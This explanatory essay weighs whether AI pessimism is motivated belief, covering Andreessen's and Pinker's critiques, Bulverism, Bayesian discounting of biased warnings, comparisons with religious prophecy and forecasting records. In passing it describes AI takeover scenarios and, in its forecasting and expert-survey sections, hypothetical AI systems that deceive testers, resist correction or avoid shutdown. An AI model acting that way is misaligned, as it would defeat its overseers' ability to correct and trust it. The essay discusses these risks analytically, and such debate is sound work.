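# The Charge That AI Pessimism Is Motivated Belief

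## What the charge says and when a motive counts as evidence

AI pessimists think there is a substantial probability that artificial intelligence will kill or permanently disempower humanity. In the usual scenario, companies build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task, before anyone knows how to control its aims, and people lose the power to correct the mistake. Writers on the subject call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Opponents call the people who warn of it "doomers", and many add that doomers hold their view for reasons other than evidence: it resembles an apocalyptic religion, it makes them feel important, or it brings in money and attention. On this account, AI pessimism is a motivated belief, one that people hold partly because it serves a wish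 or a need.

Pessimists' estimates vary a good deal. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), cites Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the doomsday scenario *AI 2027*, as putting the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, cites two more estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gives a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment will have left ordinary people dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage.

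The argument over motives resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he thought was "gambling with our lives", and Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander complained that Pinker had made or promoted claims that pessimists fear AI only because they are male and deserve no trust because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, answered that rationalists should not confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, also separated the two, replying to Pinker's arguments about intelligence before addressing what he considered Pinker's dishonourable public writing. Both men accept the distinction but disagree about who has ignored it.

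Pessimists often make the same charge against optimists, accusing them of wishful thinking. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, remarks in a parenthesis that Yann LeCun, the one founder of deep learning who says he is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. May, in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, makes the charge against writers and artists who condemn AI, saying that they grab whatever argument is at hand because the technology threatens their income and status. Since the charge fits every party this easily, it can't be used to establish which one is right.

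### Andreessen's essay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out most of the charge in "Why AI Will Save the World", a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He argues that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, so a technology that augments it should make nearly everything better. He describes the public conversation about AI as "shot through with hysterical fear and paranoia" and calls it a moral panic like earlier ones over electric lighting, cars and radio, though he allows that a panic can form around a legitimate concern. He then borrows the economists' label "Baptists and bootleggers", from American Prohibition in the 1920s, when sincere campaigners wanted alcohol banned and smugglers profited from the ban. He sees both kinds of people behind the demand for AI regulation.

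Andreessen writes that it "isn't sufficient" to identify the actors and impugn their motives, so he turns to the arguments, starting with extinction. He argues that this fear rests on a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. It is not alive, he says, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. He adds that the pessimists' position is "non-scientific", since they offer no testable hypothesis and name no finding that would falsify it. He then questions their motives, which he says he would not normally do, and offers three explanations. Some builders of AI confess guilt to claim credit for the importance of their work, some experts are paid to raise alarm, and the movement as a whole has become a millenarian cult, one that expects an upheaval to replace the present order with a purified one.

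That is the right order, but it makes the three explanations depend heavily on what comes before them. The category-error argument is not strong. A chess program is not alive either, and it still plays reliably towards checkmate. The pessimists' worry requires a system that pursues some objective very well, whether or not it is alive.

The complaint about testability is better, and it gives Andreessen his best excuse for discussing motives. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chemist Kekulé, who said he found the ring structure of benzene in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists could test the structure, so they didn't need to judge it by its origin in a dream. Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction in advance, so the public has to rely more on the judgement of people who have studied the question, and it becomes fair to ask how good that judgement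 is. Parts of the pessimists' case can be tested, however. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), points to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. The result supports the people who expected fast progress, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would turn on anyone.

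### Four accusations in one

Andreessen's explanations, like most later versions of the charge, run together claims that would each need different evidence.

A critic might mean that pessimists think catastrophe is likely because they want it to happen, an example of what psychologists call desirability bias. Taken literally, this is the least plausible form of the charge, since it implies that pessimists hope for their own deaths and their children's. A critic would have to show that pessimists prefer the outcome and that this preference raised their estimates. The critic could support the second claim by showing that, among people with the same training and information, those who most dislike the present world give the highest odds of its ending. If pessimists dread the outcome, desirability bias should lower their estimates.

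People who don't want doom can also gain from believing in it. The belief may supply a purpose, a circle of friends or a sense of seeing what others miss, and those rewards come only to someone who sincerely holds it. Andreessen's cult explanation is of this kind. Violet Hour, a contributor to an online forum for effective altruists (people who try to do good as efficiently as they can), writes that there are "plenty of incentives towards believing rosier conclusions", but that good news about AI can also mean that one's own projects were less worthwhile than one thought and one's community less effective. It would help the charge if people usually joined the community before they acquired the belief, or if they dropped the belief soon after leaving. Pointing to the rewards is not enough, because a community with friendships and a sense of purpose would form around a real danger too.

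Insincerity is a different charge from motivated belief. An insincere pessimist says that AI may kill everyone and profits from saying it, but does not believe it. Wennerberg presumes that safety researchers mean what they say, and contrasts this with the view of the technology critic Paris Marx, for whom the apocalypse is a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms. To show insincerity, a critic needs evidence that people say one thing in public and another in private, or that their actions do not match their words. "Watch their actions, not their words", Andreessen advises. The advice is sound, although a researcher who builds AI while fearing it may think that a rival would build it less carefully. Nobody can be guilty of both insincerity and motivated belief about the same claim at the same time, because a liar does not believe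 the claim. Critics who call pessimists both cultists and salesmen therefore need to say which people they mean by each.

Finally, a selection effect can mislead readers even when no one is biased or dishonest. If a thousand experts hold a wide range of opinions and journalists call only the ten most frightened, readers will get a false picture of what experts think. Andreessen has made this claim too. In an interview reported by Shin (2023) in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, he said that "the hysterics have a much bigger voice" than calmer people. A survey can test the claim by asking experts regardless of how outspoken they are. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance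 of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Journalists did not choose those respondents, but the survey would have its own selection effect if worried researchers were more willing to fill it in.

### From Bulverism to debunking

On the traditional view, even if one of these accusations is true of a particular pessimist, nothing follows about AI. Treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true is called the genetic fallacy, a term that *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) credits to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. The article's example is the argument that smoking bans are wrong because the Nazis introduced one. The argument fails because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and people would have found this out even if the Nazi party had never existed.

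C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, named the polemical version of the mistake "Bulverism" in an essay of that title, which first appeared in a magazine in 1941. He read a longer version to the Socratic Club in 1944. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, a boy named Ezekiel Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together greater than the third, and hears his mother reply: "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, because it is enough to assume the opponent is wrong and explain how the error came about. Lewis's own rule is that "you must show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why." *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), from A Pilgrim in Narnia, includes his explanation that the trick is to suggest that the other man's beliefs have causes while one's own have reasons.

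Some critics of AI pessimism accept that their own side does this. A former pessimist who now finds the doom scenarios silly writes in The Deep Dish of being embarrassed by fellow sceptics' "various Bulverisms", such as the claim that technologists have reinvented religion.

Lewis illustrates his rule with a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large sum in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can find out whether he is right only by checking the arithmetic, not by studying his state of mind. But the example depends on the friend being able to see the accounts. If the friend had only the man's word that he was rich, the man's wishes would matter a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent AI pessimists, makes a similar point in *The Genetic Fallacy*, where he argues that the causes of a belief determine how reliable it is. People trust a move by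 the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand the program that chose it, although they cannot search through the possible games themselves.

Philosophers have developed a stronger form of this argument, called the debunking argument. They try to show that the process that produced a belief does not track the truth, meaning that it would have produced the same belief even if the belief were false. If the believer has no other support, the belief is unjustified. That condition is important, because a debunker of AI pessimism who skips it repeats Bulver's mistake of explaining why people hold a belief without addressing their reasons for it.

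Even a successful debunking argument usually doesn't show that the belief is false. As Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, to infer that a belief is false, a critic would have to show that its source is "anti-reliable", producing falsehoods far more often than truths. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but so is a magic eight-ball, which still answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly. Klement's example of an anti-reliable source is teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe, but such sources are rare. Learning that a belief came from an ordinary, haphazard source only shows that the person's holding it isn't evidence either way.

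Klement also explains when a motive can weaken an argument. People often infer that a claim is true from the fact that someone believes it, on the ground that its truth best explains the belief. A critic can then propose wishful thinking or pressure to conform as a rival explanation without committing a fallacy. If the rival explanation is better, the argument fails, but the claim may still be true. One reason Williams gives for taking predictions of imminent superintelligence seriously is that many very smart and well-informed people do. This is an inference from belief to truth, and it loses force if those people have a motive for their belief. He also cites the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Anyone can examine those measurements, whatever Williams or the researchers stand to gain.

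Most actual warnings fall between the two. A reader can follow the arguments behind Shlegeris's 20%, but the number itself comes from judgement, so nobody can retrace it the way Lewis's friend retraces a sum, and the reader has to take part of it on trust. Klement allows that even in mathematics, someone who has just finished an intricate proof should be less confident of it if they worked under stress or pressure to publish. A motive can also influence which considerations a writer leaves out. Checking the steps on the page will not reveal those omissions, but reading the writer's opponents might.

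### What a biased warning is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a motive takes away. Take a reader who gives 5% to the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and who then hears an expert warn of one. The reader should ask how much more probable the warning is if the claim is true than if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the claim is true ÷ chance of the warning if it is false)

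A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose an unbiased expert would give the warning 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The ratio of 80% to 20% is 4, so the odds become 4 to 19 and the probability rises to 4/23, or about 17%. The 80% and 20% are invented, as are the figures in the table, which repeats the calculation for other experts.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the claim is true | Chance of warning if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability afterwards |
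|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased expert | 80% | 20% | 4 | about 17% |
| Expert who gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 7% |
| Expert who would warn whatever the truth | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| Expert who loses by warning | 40% | 5% | 8 | about 30% |

None of these warnings takes the reader below 5%. A warning could do so only if experts warned more often when the claim was false than when it was true, which would be anti-reliability in Klement's sense. Even at full strength, the charge of motivated belief only cancels the testimony and leaves the reader at the initial 5%, which is a high probability for the end of humanity. A critic who wants people to dismiss the danger needs arguments about AI that justify starting much lower.

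Claiming that the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 is also a strong accusation. It means that the expert would have sounded just as alarmed if AI were safe, and a critic who asserts this should be able to point to evidence, such as a record of good news that never lowered the expert's estimate. The number of experts can mislead as well. Two independent warnings, each with a ratio of 4, would raise the reader's estimate from 5% to about 46%. But if the second expert took the opinion from the first, the second warning adds almost nothing, even when neither expert has anything to gain.

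The bottom row of the table describes a statement against interest. People who lose by giving a warning have a reason to keep quiet unless they are fairly sure, so their warnings deserve more weight. Alexander's best-documented case is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. A sacrifice of that size is good evidence of sincerity. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the belief itself rewards the believer, because people also give up money for causes they are mistaken about, as cult members regularly do. Klement imagines a politician whose stand on gun control costs her campaign contributions. Voters may admire her courage, but they cannot conclude from it that her position is correct. The ratio of 8 in the table is justified only if the prospect of a loss makes experts careful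 as well as honest.

The same discount applies to reassurance. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, including AI companies. If he would call AI safe whether or not it was, his saying so should leave the reader's estimate at 5% too. But his investments do not weaken his separate argument that a machine has no goals. The heads of AI companies who warn about their own products are the hardest speakers to place. If such warnings invite regulation and frighten customers, they are statements against interest. If they work as advertising, they belong in the second or third row of the table. A reader cannot tell where the warnings belong without finding out how they affect the companies' finances.

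## The comparison with religious prophecy

Critics who call AI pessimism a religion rely on an argument with three premises, though few of them set it out in full:

1. AI pessimism has the features of an apocalyptic faith.
2. People adopt apocalyptic faiths out of need and not because of evidence.
3. The predictions of such faiths have always failed.

Critics who make this comparison conclude that the public should heavily discount the pessimists' predictions. Their claim that predicting doom meets a need in the pessimists is a debunking argument. Their claim that earlier prophecies of doom failed is an ordinary argument from past cases, and it would count against the pessimists even if no such need influenced them.

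In his a16z essay, Andreessen tries to show the resemblance by copying out Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and adding an AI counterpart in square brackets after each phrase. The coming transformation of society becomes the arrival of AI, the dramatic events that can change the world become AI bans and airstrikes on data centres, and the believers' reward is to be "acknowledged to have been correct all along".

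Pinker puts more weight on the record of failed predictions. In a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he traces predictions of doomsday from the Hebrew prophets to men with sandwich boards, then argues that scientists and technologists make them too, citing the Y2K bug. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, and in the 1990s computer scientists warned that on 1 January 2000 machines would read the year as 1900 and fail. Serious people expected planes to crash and nuclear plants to melt down. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong, even in countries that had not prepared. Pinker calls annihilation by AI a 21st-century version of the same fear, though he grants that Y2K does not make every warning a false alarm.

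"Apocalyptic AI", a 2008 article by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, compares ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The ancient believers felt alienated from their world and expected God to replace it and give them glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil instead expected evolution to lead to a machine paradise where people live on as uploaded minds. Geraci was therefore writing about hope, since his two main authors looked forward to the future they described.

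In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to fear. Thelot finds six stages in most millenarian stories: a soiled present, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by some higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies are flawed, technology promises to free people from them, mass unemployment follows, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, a researcher solves the problem, and an age of abundance begins. Thelot infers that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

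### How good the resemblance is

The comparison fits well on imminence. Millenarians usually expect the end in their own lifetime, and so do many AI pessimists, Shlegeris within a year and Hubinger within ten. Their dates are less definite than a prophet's. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, with medians between 2028 and 2032, and Yudkowsky deliberately gives no date. But many people who look forward to superintelligence also expect it soon, so imminence doesn't distinguish the pessimists.

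The idea of a small group who see the truth partly fits AI pessimism. The community around Yudkowsky is recognisable and has its own forums and vocabulary. But it publishes its arguments at great length and does not claim a private revelation. The worried researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues are also too many and too scattered to be a sect.

The resemblance is much weaker on salvation. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), points out that millenarians expect society to become a permanent utopia, while people who fear a technological apocalypse expect it to be destroyed. Landau-Taylor is not defending the pessimists, since he thinks the case for imminent AI doom rests on little more than a shared feeling among experts.

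Many of the same people do believe in an AI paradise, which strengthens the comparison. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky holds that a superintelligence whose goals exactly matched humanity's would create a permanent utopia. An important difference is that in the Book of Revelation the faithful reach paradise through the catastrophe. AI pessimists think of extinction and paradise as alternatives, and extinction would rule out paradise for good. Thelot wrongly attributes the Revelation sequence to them, describing a cataclysm that is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise".

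AI pessimism also lacks the reward that religious prophecy promises believers. If the pessimists are right and nobody listens, they die with everyone else, and nobody is left to acknowledge that they were right. If someone makes AI safe, sceptics benefit as much as believers. Anything pessimists gain from their belief must therefore come before the predicted catastrophe.

Andreessen closes these gaps by stretching the definition. In brackets, he lists AI bans both among the dramatic events that change the world and as the purified world that follows. He takes the transformed society to mean AI utopia, dystopia "and/or end of the world", which covers most possible futures. Thelot's stages are just as loose. One example of a last-minute rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid, so a sober programme of asteroid defence would fit the pattern even though asteroids do hit the Earth.

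The same method applies to Andreessen. In his essay, he says AI may save the world, calls its spread a moral obligation, and predicts a never-ending cycle of rising prosperity. This is closer to what Geraci studied than a forecast of extinction is. If resembling religious prophecy discredits a prediction, it discredits accelerationist predictions at least as much as pessimistic ones.

### Need and evidence

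Even if AI pessimism perfectly resembled religious prophecy, the resemblance would matter only if beliefs that follow this pattern generally come from the believer's psychological needs. Nuclear war and climate change are difficult cases for that claim, because both make good apocalyptic stories. The atomic scientists had a sin to confess, a Doomsday Clock that they set at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, and in some cases a hope of world government. Climate change has prophets, a rising flood and a purified economy that runs on sunlight. None of this changes the physics of hydrogen bombs or carbon dioxide. Pinker's essay groups AI with Y2K but lists climate change and nuclear war as real threats that nobody is close to solving. He rightly separates them from AI by arguing about each danger in turn, and the comparison with prophets does not help him tell them apart.

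A critic might accept the religious parallel for AI and reject it for climate change. Climate scientists extend causal processes that they can already measure, and they have a long record of forecasts that came true. AI researchers spent decades promising machines that did not arrive, and they now predict a break with all previous history. These differences are real, although recent progress has greatly weakened the point about broken promises. But they all concern the evidence, so a critic who relies on them has dropped the religious argument and is now claiming that the evidence for AI doom is weaker than the evidence for dangerous warming. A pessimist could agree with that claim and still be very worried.

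Landau-Taylor has a more modest version of the argument, which I think is the best one available to critics. On this view, the Western public has had a strong appetite since the First World War for stories in which technology destroys civilisation. Intellectuals describe a danger that would be fatal at some conceivable extreme. Popularisers then drop the caveats and claim that the extreme is coming soon. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original case. Such an appetite would lead people to exaggerate dangers without having to invent them, so readers have reason to be suspicious of a prediction's scale and timing. Landau-Taylor accepts that each case still needs judging on its technical merits.

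The philosopher Neil Levy agrees in *Dreaming of the End of the World* that people find apocalyptic stories attractive and should discount them for that reason, but he asks by how much. He suggests two signs that someone is enjoying such a story without really believing it: they accept transparently weak evidence, and their behaviour doesn't change. In an Ipsos poll taken in May 2012, 8% of people around the world named that December as the date of the apocalypse, yet few seem to have taken out large loans, which they would not have had to repay if the world ended. Climate scientists, by contrast, gather evidence under hostile scrutiny, and some decide not to have children. Levy thinks it is too soon to say which group the AI experts resemble.

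Pessimists' behaviour offers some evidence that they are sincere. Kokotajlo put his equity at risk, which people don't do for entertainment, though small cults have sincere members too. Levy replies that such members are always few, because hardly anyone acts on a belief in the apocalypse without good evidence. The survey by Grace and colleagues gives the pessimists less support here, because respondents gave up nothing by writing down 10%.

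### Counting the failures

Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public predictions of the apocalypse. None has come true, so one might put the base rate at zero.

But only survivors can keep such a list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 200 predictions of extinction had an independent 1% chance of coming true. The chance of surviving all of them would be 0.99^200, or about 13%. A civilisation that survived would have the same unbroken record of failed predictions as one that had never been in danger, so neither could tell from the record alone whether it had been in danger.

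This defence has limits. It applies only to predictions that would have left nobody alive to count them if they had come true. Plenty of people would have survived the famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast for the 1970s in *The Population Bomb*. Survivors can also look for narrow escapes. If technologies that could kill everyone were common, history should contain many that killed a large part of humanity.

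Even the predictions that can be counted as failures are harder to score than they look. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. In the war that followed, bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, and by Landau-Taylor's estimate around 7% of Europe's population died. Baldwin was wrong about civilisation, but a listener who dismissed him as another prophet of doom would have made the worse mistake. Other predictions fail because people act on them, as when countries replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Y2K, however, is a good example for Pinker because the countries that did nothing to prepare were also fine.

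Many warnings are also conditional. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody has yet built the superhuman AI the title refers to, so the prediction has not failed.

The result depends largely on the choice of comparison class. Yudkowsky and Soares say that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) replies that history is also full of catastrophes that never came, from Malthus's population apocalypse to Y2K. Both lists are accurate. When critics group Yudkowsky with failed prophets, he calls this "reference class tennis", in which each side picks whichever class suits it. He argues that base rates work when the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. A student who has finished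 every essay the day before the deadline will probably do so again, but he thinks superintelligence is too unlike the Book of Revelation to be judged by the same base rate, and that the only way to judge it is to think about causes.

That is a reasonable reply, but it depends heavily on people reasoning well about causes when nothing corrects their mistakes, and Yudkowsky's own record is not reassuring. As The Guardian notes, he once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes each stage of his career as guided by a dramatic and confident belief about technology. This record is far better evidence than two thousand years of religious prophecy, because it concerns the same man reasoning in the same way. It is a good reason not to defer to Yudkowsky, but it has little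 bearing on people who reached their conclusions without relying on him.

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, who at 90 still thought he had only got the dates wrong. It repeats a question that the writer Stewart Brand asked about Ehrlich: how many years must the world fail to end before the prophet admits a mistake? If a forecaster gives a probability and a date, we can use Bayes' rule to answer this. Shlegeris put the chance of disaster within a year at about 20%. A year without disaster would be 80% likely on his view and nearly certain on a sceptic's, so it would lower the odds that he is right and the sceptic wrong by about a fifth. Ten such forecasts in a row, each followed by a year without disaster, would lower the odds by about nine-tenths. A forecaster who won't give dates can't be tested this way, and on that point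 the complaint about Yudkowsky is fair.

### Whether believers give up

The same article predicts that Yudkowsky will keep warning long after events have refuted him. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a famous study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, appears to show believers doing this. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. The group expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. Neither came. Martin then reported a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the members became more convinced and began to seek converts, which they had previously avoided. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change some of their beliefs to relieve a conflict between them.

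In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it. The group had been seeking converts for months. Its leading member, the physician Charles Laughead, sent out press releases in August and September and lost his university job for proselytising. After the flood failed to arrive, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and observers invented psychic messages. Later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses mostly found that failed predictions reduced conviction or recruitment. In a companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly argues that scholars overestimated how often such groups survive because the survivors are easier to study, and that the most common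 outcome is that the group ends.

Not everyone accepts all of Kelly's revision. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after 1954, and that flaws in one study damage the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. A commenter on the rationalist forum LessWrong, in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, notes that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail and then campaigned to spread it, much as their theory would predict. The commenter adds that one of Yudkowsky's essays on group belief cites the study. Either way, critics can no longer use Martin's followers as proof that a doomsday group will keep its beliefs despite any refutation. Members of a group can abandon a specific prophecy but keep their wider outlook, and that would be the more likely outcome for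 AI pessimism if its predicted dates kept passing.

### Forecasts that have come due

Andreessen complained that the pessimists offer no testable hypothesis. But they and their critics have disagreed for years about how fast AI would improve, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Williams cites, collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. In the most striking miss, the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal, but Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports similar underestimates on three other tests.

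| Outcome that AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. An earlier contest run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), progress on the MATH benchmark was at the far end of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. The machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters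 still underestimated progress. In 2021 Kokotajlo, one of the pessimists, wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams, who is sceptical about imminent superintelligence, says it has held up surprisingly well.

Success in predicting capabilities does not confirm predictions of extinction. Kurzweil also expected rapid progress, but he expects it to end in paradise. A gold medal in 2025 was about as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's, so it does not favor either view. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risks.

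The record therefore answers only part of the complaint about testability. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the rest of the complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that their book lacks the evidence its title calls for. That evidence would have to concern whether capable systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, deceive the people testing them or resist correction. Researchers can look for all three behaviours in systems too weak to be dangerous. If these behaviours became rarer as AI grew more capable, and stayed rare when the systems had real opportunities to misbehave, pessimists ought to lower their estimates.

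## The claim that believing in doom confers importance

Many critics think AI pessimists gain importance from their belief. Any such reward would have to come before the catastrophe they predict. Critics use "importance" to mean both a private feeling and public standing. People who think the next few years will settle humanity's fate may feel that their own lives matter more, especially if they hope to help. Public standing depends on other people finding the person who warns of catastrophe serious and clever.

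In his 2018 essay, Pinker mentions both a private and a public reward for believing in doom. He illustrates the private reward by quoting the author and academic Eric Zencey, who saw a "seduction in apocalyptic thinking" because, in the Last Days, "one's actions, one's very life, take on historical meaning". He attributes the public reward to a "market among social commentators for gravitas", in which people seem responsible if they spread fear and naive if they stay measured.

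Pinker argues that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the extinctions, so a probability of 1% or 0.01% only reports how confident somebody feels. He thinks such reports tend to be too high, partly because frightening possibilities come easily to mind and partly because commentators gain by sounding grave. It is fair to raise motives here, since readers have to take a forecaster's confidence on trust. But his argument shows that the estimates are too high only if the pressures pushing them up are stronger than those pushing them down, such as the fear of ridicule or the wish to see one's children grow up, and his essay doesn't compare the two.

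Andreessen makes this charge against a narrower group, the people who build AI and also warn about it. He quotes a remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and later expressed remorse. The mathematician John von Neumann, who also worked on the bomb, reportedly said, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen suggests that sounding the alarm is the most dramatic way to claim importance for one's work without openly boasting.

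Oppenheimer's bomb worked, which weakens the quip as an objection to AI pessimism. A confession can serve as a boast only if the sin was large, so a warning about AI may be both vain and accurate. Builders who want to seem important can also promise to cure cancer, which is less likely to attract regulators. And the quip doesn't apply to pessimists with no AI work to take credit for, such as Alexander, a psychiatrist.

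### What psychologists have measured

The research closest to Zencey's idea comes from the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who argues that people have a basic need to matter. When humiliation or failure threatens that need, he argues, they become more receptive to causes that promise to restore their significance. For *The Road to Extremism* (2018), David Webber, Kruglanski and colleagues surveyed imprisoned militants in the Philippines and Sri Lanka, then ran experiments with Americans. In both the surveys and the experiments, a loss of significance went with a stronger desire for certainty, and that desire went with more extreme views.

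The study gives only weak support to the charge against AI pessimists. It concerned political extremism, and a need to matter can draw people to sound causes as well as mad ones. The link through certainty also fits some pessimists badly. Someone who craves a definite answer would be unlikely to say "maybe 20%", as Shlegeris does. Yudkowsky's confidence that superhuman AI would kill everyone fits the theory better.

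The usual evidence on public standing is a pair of experiments that the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1983 as "Brilliant but Cruel". As The Dish's *(How does one describe being good at sucking at something?)* (2014) recounts, Amabile gave 55 students excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same reviewer. She removed the reviewer's name and edited each review into a favourable and an unfavourable version. The students thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent "by a lot", and less warm. According to the paper's abstract, which *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* reprints, this happened even when independent judges had rated the positive review better and more forceful. *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes a companion study in which people gave harsher ratings when they thought their audience had higher status than they did. Together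 the results suggest that harshness can impress people and that some people use it to do so.

However, Amabile's reviewers were criticising somebody else's work, not predicting a disaster. In the argument over AI, the pessimists' critics are often the ones who most resemble the harsh reviewer. Pinker calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", and the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls them "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". If harshness makes a speaker look clever, both men benefit from it.

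Research on cynicism also may not apply to AI pessimists. *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht, 2018) concluded that, contrary to popular belief, cynics are not especially competent. It defines a cynic as someone who thinks self-interest ultimately drives human behaviour. An AI pessimist need not think that, and someone who says that pessimists only want attention comes much closer to thinking it.

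Pinker would do better to cite Pascal Boyer and Nora Parren's *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (2015). In five studies, they asked participants which of two sources knew more, when only one had mentioned a danger. Participants tended to choose that source, and the researchers found that a general preference for negative information did not explain the choice. This is good support for the idea that warnings earn people gravitas, at least when the danger is an ordinary one. The studies don't show whether warnings have the same effect when the danger sounds like science fiction.

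Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that those least concerned about AI were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A single survey can't show whether people worry because they understand the arguments, as a pessimist will say, or look for arguments because they already worry, as a critic can answer.

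Nobody appears to have tested whether a need for significance, or a wish to look clever, raises AI pessimists' estimates. In a simple test, researchers could ask half of a group to recall a humiliation, as in work on significance loss, and then ask everyone for the odds that AI will cause human extinction and the odds that it will end disease and poverty. If the half who recalled a humiliation gave higher odds for both, the need to matter would be making people expect dramatic outcomes of any kind, and the charge would apply equally to optimists. Until someone does this, the claim about importance is a plausible guess drawn from studies of people other than AI pessimists.

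### Pinker's wider case

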